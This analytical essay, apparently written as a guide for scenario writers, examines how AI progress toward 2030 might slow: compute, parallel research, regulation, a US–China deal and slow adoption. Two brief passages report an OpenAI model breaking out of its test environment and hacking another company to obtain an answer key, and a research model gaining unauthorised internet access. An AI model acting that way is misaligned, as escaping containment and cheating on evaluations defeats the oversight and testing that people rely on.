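The evidence since then is mixed. After the jump that Mythos brought, Anthropic's progress returned to its earlier rate for two months, even though its staff were using Mythos in their own research. Wiblin took this as a sign that the jump came from the model's size. But METR's October estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled suggests that the need for experiments hasn't prevented a speed-up, though it may limit how large it becomes.

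Genewein and colleagues think AI can probably make up for the growing difficulty of research for a while. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months at no extra cost. But they add that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

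*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, Epoch AI, July 2026) explains why adding researchers may stop helping. Two teams that make the same discovery are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time. Trammell sees two obstacles. Some steps have to happen in order, since a researcher can't learn from a training run before it ends. Large groups also have to avoid duplication, share results and fit their work together.

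Suppose an improvement takes ten weeks, six for work that many researchers can share and four for a training run. With unlimited researchers, the six weeks could shrink to almost nothing. Research would still go at most two and a half times faster unless someone found a way to shorten the run. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI models themselves in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that some problems, including some kinds of mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, require steps that must follow one another, so adding more chips in parallel won't help much.

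Progress after AI takes over research depends on how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing and coordinating the work. If those methods improve as fast as the supply of research effort grows, Trammell expects progress to keep accelerating, as standard economic models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly still, progress may settle at a new, faster rate. He doesn't claim to know which will happen, because hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which adding agents stops helping.

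This argument has good replies, several of which Trammell makes himself. Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share their complete records, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. AI researchers may become more insightful as well as more numerous. Even in his most pessimistic case, automation could leave research moving faster than it does today. Limits on parallel work can therefore explain why AI research doesn't lead to an explosion, but a scenario in which progress slows needs another cause, such as a shortage of chips.

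### Where progress could level off

Genewein and colleagues think AI progress is unlikely to stop at about human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. By human level they mean roughly the ability of a median person at most mental tasks. Nothing about chips, data or algorithms would make progress stop at exactly that point. Even if each system did stop there, a company could run millions of copies, speed them up and have them share everything they learned. Such a group might achieve far more than any person.

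Their argument is weaker for a single system. They discuss the possibility that a model trained on human writing can only work with concepts that people have already invented. A model that had only the knowledge of a few centuries ago, for example, would probably never have arrived at general relativity. This limit could keep an individual system near human level. The recent proofs in mathematics don't rule that out, because most of them probably use existing concepts. It is also unclear whether a million near-identical copies would think of much that one copy wouldn't. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

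A plateau is therefore likely to be uneven. AI already exceeds nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but is worse than a competent shopkeeper at running a shop. If progress stopped tomorrow, AI would be left with that mixture of abilities, and no single level would describe it. A plateau where AI matches an average professional at everything is one of the least likely, though it is the easiest to imagine. A writer should decide which limit takes effect and work out how it affects each ability.

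The number of AI systems would also keep growing after their abilities levelled off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would make it about 250 times cheaper after four years. That assumes algorithms keep getting more efficient; better hardware alone would make the task about five times cheaper. If a stall lasted until 2030, the same money could therefore buy anywhere from several times to several hundred times as much AI work, depending on whether algorithms had kept improving.

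### Which limits a new scenario can use

A scenario written in December 2026 shouldn't claim that AI can't produce original mathematics, work out the rules of an unfamiliar game or improve at all with practice. It also shouldn't have progress stop simply because developers run out of web text or because longer reasoning costs too much.

The most credible remaining technical cause of a slowdown is that skills AI learns on checkable problems may carry over poorly to messy work. This could hold back all the leading developers at once, but it might hardly show up in METR's time horizon, which is based largely on tasks with clear right answers. The horizon could keep doubling every few months while AI still couldn't run a profitable café. A writer who chooses this cause would need to define "slow" using both the time horizon and a measure of messy work, such as AA-Briefcase.

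Shallow learning on the job can support the same story if it persists over weeks or months, but the game tests don't cover periods that long. A shortage of specialist data can explain slow progress in particular fields. The need to wait for experiments works best combined with a limit on compute, because it explains why millions of AI researchers can't quickly make up for missing chips.

None of these limits is a good reason to expect AI to stop improving at programming and mathematics before 2030. A writer who wants technical limits to stall progress completely would have to assume that reinforcement learning stops working even where a computer can check the answers, and the results from the autumn of 2026 are evidence against this.

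## Slowdown from law, public opposition and slow adoption

People could slow AI progress even if chips and technical limits don't. Governments or developers could do it on purpose, though that would require a political decision that lasts. A slowdown could also happen without anyone intending it, if customers take so long to make real use of AI that revenue disappoints and investors stop paying for bigger systems.

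### From an incident to a binding limit

Several things have to happen before an AI incident leads a government to limit how capable models can become. In 2026, campaigners for a slowdown could cite two striking events. Daniel Kokotajlo recounts the first in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez: an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. In the second, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that these events made safety the main subject of debate about AI that September. But by December the US government had still not limited the capabilities of US developers' models.

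For public opposition to slow AI, people have to blame the development of AI itself. If they blame a careless company, criminals or a foreign government, the likely responses are lawsuits, better security or a faster arms race. Their concern also has to last. Sinha counts at least one surge of alarm a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and AI development has continued through every surge.

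For public opposition to slow AI development, people have to want limits on building AI as well as on using it. Anger about jobs or children's safety tends to produce rules about use. A ban on AI in hiring, for example, might reduce AI companies' revenue but wouldn't stop them from training new models.

The government also has to believe that slowing down won't let a rival win. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. His argument is plausible while China is behind, but Chinese developers could eventually pass the point where the Americans had stopped.

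Finally, the law needs a limit that inspectors can check. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that today's AI systems already have those traits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the amount of computation in a training run, which is easier to measure, and banning dangerous research.

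A third option is to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. Casar called this a priority for the next Congress. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued against drastic restrictions, also considers it a better target than computation. Because people with such different views favour this target, it may be the most likely basis for a law. It would be hard to decide where the ban should start, since AI already does much of the research at companies such as Anthropic.

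### How long a limit could last

A company can pause its own AI development much faster than a government can stop it. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

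Such short pauses hardly affect the frontier. The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so even if every leading developer had stopped for those 11 days, the horizon would be only about 7% shorter. For the average doubling time to rise to seven months, all of them would have to stop for almost half of every year.

Governments can also act without passing a law. On 19 November, a US agency began to require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import. Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, one of those developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Like other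 export controls, the rule mainly slows followers, but it shows that one government can slow developers in another country by restricting their access to chips.

| | Who it binds | How long it could last | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | One developer | Days to months | Rivals carry on, and investors press the company to resume |
| National law or rule | Developers in one country, and foreign ones that need its chips | Years, until a later government changes it | Vague definitions, exemptions, foreign rivals that catch up |
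| International agreement | Nearly all leading developers, if the United States and China both join | Perhaps one to three decades | Secret projects, one side's withdrawal, training that gets too cheap to police |

A national law would matter most in the United States, which has most of the leading developers. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so an American freeze might keep the frontier from advancing for about a year, or longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models. After that, the frontier would advance only as fast as Chinese developers could manage with fewer chips.

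An agreement between the United States and China could last longer, but they have barely begun to negotiate one. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither side announced a limit on the pace of development.

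### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for such a limit is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would slowly increase their systems' abilities.

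Under the plan, the two governments declare where their chips are and temporarily stop new training runs while they negotiate. In the early 2030s they let AI improve again, up to a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at the level of the best human experts and use vast numbers of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If that takes longer than expected, the pause can continue.

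To avoid relying on trust, the plan would require companies to publish their research and inspectors from each country to monitor the other's data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments could locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

Life would change quickly under Plan A. The world economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually have to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Frontier AI stops advancing for several years, but only after it has caught up with the best human experts, so a writer who wants a world where AI stays roughly as it was in 2026 can't use this scenario.

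Alexander gives three reasons for not going even more slowly. The agreement might collapse. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Either side might also use hidden chips to build superintelligence, which would take more than a decade by Plan A's estimate. And as chips and algorithms improve, people might eventually be able to build dangerous AI on a university's computers, and there would be too many of those to inspect. A complete stop, called Plan S, would avoid the risks of building more capable AI, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) says that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

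The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives one reason to think even that may be too high. To attract China, the plan offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse to grant either. Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to monitor and deter cheating but hardly covers how the two governments would make decisions together, which they would have to do every time they raised the limit.

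### AI as normal technology

The second route starts from the long time people take to put a new technology to use. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to change the world a great deal.

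Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and institutions change. AI's benefits and harms come mostly from use, so an invention affects the economy only after it has passed through the other three stages.

The next premise is that each stage has its own speed limit. Developers often have to improve products through real-world use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing millions of times. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

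Adoption is especially slow where errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests miss. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

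Even where mistakes matter less, organisations take time to change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electric motors did little to raise productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after the first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will also take decades.

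Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. Citing the essay as a reason to expect slow progress at the frontier misreads it in the same way.

### Two replies

More than a billion people now use AI, only about four years after ChatGPT appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that user counts are poor evidence of how much people use AI or what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT also reached its first 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million.

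These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and revenue is a better measure of serious use than the number of users. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. But GO-Science's figures on firms suggest that much of this growth may come from a fairly small group of heavy users. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that most workplaces will adopt AI slowly, but wrong about the workplaces that matter most to AI companies.

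The other reply, made by the *AI 2027* team in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is that AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers. The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that claims about what it can't do no longer matter. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this self-improvement may have begun.

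Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their 2025 guide that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still thinks their framework is correct until something like that happens. Even then, he doesn't expect any laboratory result to suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note on Anthropic's figures for AI doing AI research, he writes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research too, because they do the work that is hard to specify as a task.

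His position is still defensible for the economy as a whole, but it is weaker for frontier AI development, since an AI developer faces the fewest obstacles to adopting AI. It knows the systems well, can check much of their work automatically, and can reorganise its research without a regulator's approval.

### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, the two teams published a joint article in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the results wouldn't be normal at all. Neither team expected this before 2029, and the three people on the *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

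Both teams thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they wouldn't have been surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. High benchmark scores may therefore not lead to much use.

Progress since then has in some respects been faster than they expected. They named ARC-AGI-3 as a test that AI might master by 2027 or 2028, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on one set-up in September 2026. They also expected that AI still wouldn't discover new science independently in early 2029, which the results of 2026 make doubtful, at least for mathematics.

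The two teams' policy recommendations depend less on dates. Both want independent audits, whistleblower protections, and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. They also agree that a secret burst of rapid improvement would be dangerous, but they differ on whether automated research would lead to one or run into limits outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data.

### From slow adoption to slow progress

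Slow adoption would slow frontier AI development only if AI companies' revenue fell short of what they need, investors stopped covering the difference, and developers had no other way to pay for compute.

If AI's share of working hours rose from 3.5% to 50% over 40 years, it would grow about 7% a year on average, but OpenAI's spending commitments make sense only if its revenue roughly doubles each year. AI companies could charge more per hour as their systems did more valuable work, but higher prices alone couldn't close that gap for long.

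Revenue has grown much faster than 7% so far, so the writer of a slow-progress scenario has to explain what changes. Eager customers, such as software companies, might reach the limit of what they can use while hospitals, banks and public offices are still years from large-scale use. Revenue would level off until those institutions caught up, even though AI kept improving. OpenAI's two months of flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with this explanation, but also with customers moving to Anthropic. A writer would need to show that revenue was levelling off across the industry.

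Investors might then cut back, which would slow compute growth as any market correction would. With fewer chips for experiments and training, better AI would arrive later, and reluctant customers would have less reason to change their minds.

This loop could break if developers cut prices to attract new customers, or if governments paid for compute for military reasons. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could also make progress with less money. But that research still needs chips, and if customers don't pay for them, someone else must. The reply that developers can use their own systems is therefore stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor than against a scenario in which the money runs out.

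### When the slowdown ends

Chips and research may keep improving during a pause in training, and when the pause ends, developers can use everything they have built up. A slump in investment leaves them much less to draw on afterwards, because they keep using all the chips they can afford, and the chips they would otherwise have bought are never made.

Suppose each kind of slowdown lasts two years. At recent rates, the world's AI compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and algorithms get about three times more efficient. The table shows how much effective compute developers would have ready but not yet used for training:

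| Two-year slowdown | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Unused gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, but chip-making and research continue | About 6-fold | 9-fold | About 56-fold |
| Training and chip-making stop, but research continues | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Training, chip-making and research all stop | None | None | None |
| Investment halves, but developers keep training | About 2-fold | Up to 9-fold | Almost none |

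The figure of 56 is an upper limit. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large training runs, because researchers learn a lot from them, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. But even a fraction of that gain could make up much of the lost progress within months. A scenario that stops training in 2028 and lets it resume in 2030 should therefore include a jump in 2030, or explain what prevents one.

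Plan A holds back algorithms from about 2030 but lets the world keep building chips. Tom Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

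The plan is meant to make the build-up reversible. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them if the deal failed. Davidson doubts that either government would detect cheating in time or go through with the destruction. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own too, and the cheating country might already have copied its best models elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

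Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly, though he isn't sure this is the safer approach. Governments could build more data centres later if it went badly, but would be unlikely to agree to demolish existing ones. However, algorithms are easier to steal or hide than data centres, and people may find the resulting AI harder to understand and control.

If slow adoption caused the slowdown, progress in frontier abilities would recover only gradually after investors returned, because data centres take so long to build. The use of AI could grow much faster, because customers could start using existing systems. A health ministry would then have to prepare for a sudden rise in demand for familiar AI. After a failed pause, it might instead have only weeks or months to prepare for AI that nobody had used before.

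## Turning a slowdown into dates

A writer can't date a slowdown from the time-horizon curve alone, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first. METR warns that fitting an S-shaped curve to only its early part is unreliable, since small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The writer has to base the slowdown on a driver of progress, such as compute, whose future someone can estimate separately.

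The writer then needs a rule for how much the horizon's growth slows when the driver slows. The OECD's rule, in which each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, isn't tied to any driver. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a rule for compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

### From compute to time horizon

Like Cotra, they assume that ability depends on effective compute:

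Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the gain from better algorithms. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

The next step is to rewrite this in growth rates. Let g(Y) be the growth rate of Y, meaning the slope of its line on a logarithmic chart. As in Cotra's model, the growth rates of compute and algorithms add, so

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

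Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute with the same algorithms would make the horizon nearly three times as long.

Algorithms improve because developers run experiments. For this, the derivation borrows a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

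The left side is how fast A rises over time, t, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that developers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this rate, and past improvements lower it. The rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

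Finally, suppose that training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's total research compute, R. Then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady rates at which the horizon and compute both grew from 2019 to 2025. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The horizon slows some months after compute does, because algorithms keep benefiting from earlier growth in compute and new models take time to train.

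### The evidence for the rule

If γ is constant, models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the lines for different model families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained most of the variation within the families, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit).

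The line flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small, medium and large Llama models on the same text, so the large ones had too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

This support is modest. It comes from two families and 30 data points, and the researchers, who don't consider it decisive, estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A line that bends downwards fits slightly better than a straight one. In their projection, a compute slowdown delays week-long tasks by two years if the line is straight and by seven if it bends.

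For that projection, they reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending up to 2030. Compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI reaches 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend had continued. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

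The 2026 measurements are far ahead of both lines. At METR's latest rate, the horizon passes a working month of 167 hours in July 2027. If the growth of compute had halved on the day METR published that measurement, the rule would still predict month-long tasks in February 2028, about a year before the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for no slowdown.

The ratio behind the rule has changed too. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. In 2026 the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's compute has probably been growing about fourfold, allowing for better chips. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon is growing about 1.7 times as fast as compute. Something other than compute has sped up, and the dates a writer arrives at depend heavily on what it was.

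### A worked example

The calculation needs a start date, a target and four numbers. Let n be the number of doublings between the starting horizon and the target, d the current doubling time in months, s the number of months until the slowdown begins, and f the fraction of compute growth that remains. The time to the target is then

T = s + (n × d − s) / f

If n × d is less than s, AI reaches the target before the slowdown begins, and T is just n × d.

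The fraction f applies to growth on a logarithmic scale. Compute that quadruples every year doubles twice a year, so at half that growth it doubles once a year. Halving the percentage increase instead, from 300% to 150% a year, would leave compute growing 2.5-fold a year and understate the slowdown.

METR's November measurement gives a horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. On the current trend that takes about 20 months, until July 2028. The table shows when AI would reach it if compute growth fell:

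| Compute growth falls | To half its rate | To a quarter of its rate |
|---|---|---|
| At once | April 2030 | August 2033 |
| After 12 months | April 2029 | August 2030 |
| After 18 months | October 2028 | February 2029 |
| After 24 months | July 2028 (no delay) | July 2028 (no delay) |

The start date of a slowdown matters as much as its depth. If progress slows to a quarter of its earlier pace in 18 months, AI can do year-long tasks sooner than if progress slows to half its earlier pace in 12 months. A slowdown that begins in two years doesn't delay that milestone.

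A slowdown delays harder targets more, because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, it is about eight hours. If compute growth then halves after a year, AI reaches year-long tasks eight months late at 50% success and almost 17 months late at 80%. This is also why Whitfill and colleagues found such a long delay at 80%.

Errors in the starting horizon also shift the dates more when growth is slower. If growth is half as fast, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shifts them by almost nine months instead of four. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises AI's horizons by 28–47%, which would make every date one or two months earlier at the trend rate of growth. METR's stronger testers may have tended to get the harder tasks, though the available data couldn't test this. That would be a more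 serious problem because it could change the doubling time itself.

### From a spending forecast to a path

Real slowdowns rarely happen in one step. The forecast in which spending by cloud companies levels off, for example, slows the growth of the world's AI compute a little more each year. To turn it into a path, the writer divides each year's growth by the growth on trend, using logarithms, and slows the horizon by the same proportion:

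| Year | World compute, on trend | World compute, if spending levels off | Share of trend growth | Horizon at year's end, on trend | Horizon at year's end, if spending levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 83% | 530 hours | 350 hours |
| 2028 | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 64% | 5,300 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 2029 | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 44% | 53,000 hours | 4,300 hours |

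In this scenario, AI reaches year-long tasks around April 2029, eight months later than on trend. By the end of 2029, it can do tasks that take two working years, compared with more than 26 on trend. But the horizon's doubling time doesn't pass seven months, the threshold for "slow", until 2029, so a writer who wants slow growth in 2028 needs a harsher driver.

The slowdown would be milder still if models trail compute by six months, which shrinks the delay to year-long tasks from eight months to about four. The leading developers could also keep their compute growing faster than the world total for a while by taking over other companies' chips, so their compute is the better input whenever an estimate is available.

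The assumption with the largest effect is that the horizon's recent growth depends on compute as its earlier growth did. Part of the recent speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of developers' compute. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first, but once it takes up a large share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If it reached that limit now and the old seven-month doubling time returned, halving the growth of compute would stretch the doubling time to 14 months, and AI would reach year-long tasks in the middle of 2033. With the same halving but today's faster pace as the baseline, it would reach them in April 2030.

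### Who does the research

In the derivation, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an explosion in which AI improves its own software without extra chips. They made it partly because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck and partly to keep the mathematics simple.

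In an appendix they relax it. Research effort becomes a mixture of experimental compute and labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The new symbol, α, is the weight on labour, which an earlier estimate for OpenAI put at about 0.67. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With these figures, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human staff barely changes the result.

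AI staff could matter much more, because their numbers and skill can grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, the same equation implies that useful research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to fully offset the halving. No company could hire people that quickly, but one might reach that rate by improving its AI.

Evidence that AI is adding useful labour has built up quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing only the model. However, the experiment covered a single task, and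 its result, a script's running time, is one that a computer can check.

Results inside OpenAI look more uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's researchers now write more code and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to increase by less, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

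AI labour also needs chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to several million dollars a year per person. A developer short of compute would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around the loop that the compute-only model leaves out. In its AI Futures Model, software progress depends on human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute. As AI improves, agents take over more of the coding and get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Both changes speed up software progress, which produces better AI.

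The group first used METR's time horizon to estimate when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. But it was never clear how long a horizon AI would need to reach that point, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So in August 2026 the group gave most weight instead to uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

A simple version of the calculation extrapolates the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at the point where AI could replace the programmers. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. These inputs are uncertain. In surveys, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven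 months later, at 4, but the group suspects that the staff overestimate it.

METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled since October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

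All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations, based on measures such as research taste and the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027, counting only the runs that match METR's estimate.

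Anyone building a slow scenario should take this seriously. The group's August forecast was too slow, as many forecasts of AI progress have been, and several methods point to roughly the same period. But many of these methods rely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Lifland and colleagues, who published five days after METR, warned that their modelling might contain errors. The median also fell by more than a year in three months, which suggests that the next surprise could move it a long way again, in either direction.

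Forecasters gave rapid acceleration low odds before this evidence appeared. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018, which is three times the pace. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Anthropic's doubling is slower than that and has lasted about a year, so the question is still open.

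### When the loop feeds itself

AI could soon do nearly all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026) separates these two possibilities in *Updates from METR report* by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI brought a large increase in labour. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second. Doubling the pace without a shortage of compute rules out the view that labour can hardly help, but a shortage could still appear later. Some better algorithms might also be discoverable only in larger training runs, which need more chips. The third stage looks somewhat stronger, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for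 a given amount of effort.

The equation with labour can be extended to show what is at stake. Suppose AI does all the research, and each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds q% to the useful labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. With no new chips, progress then speeds up over time only if

q × α × (λ/β) > 1

Whitfill and colleagues use 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, so q would have to be above about 1.6. That means each doubling of efficiency would have to roughly triple the useful labour.

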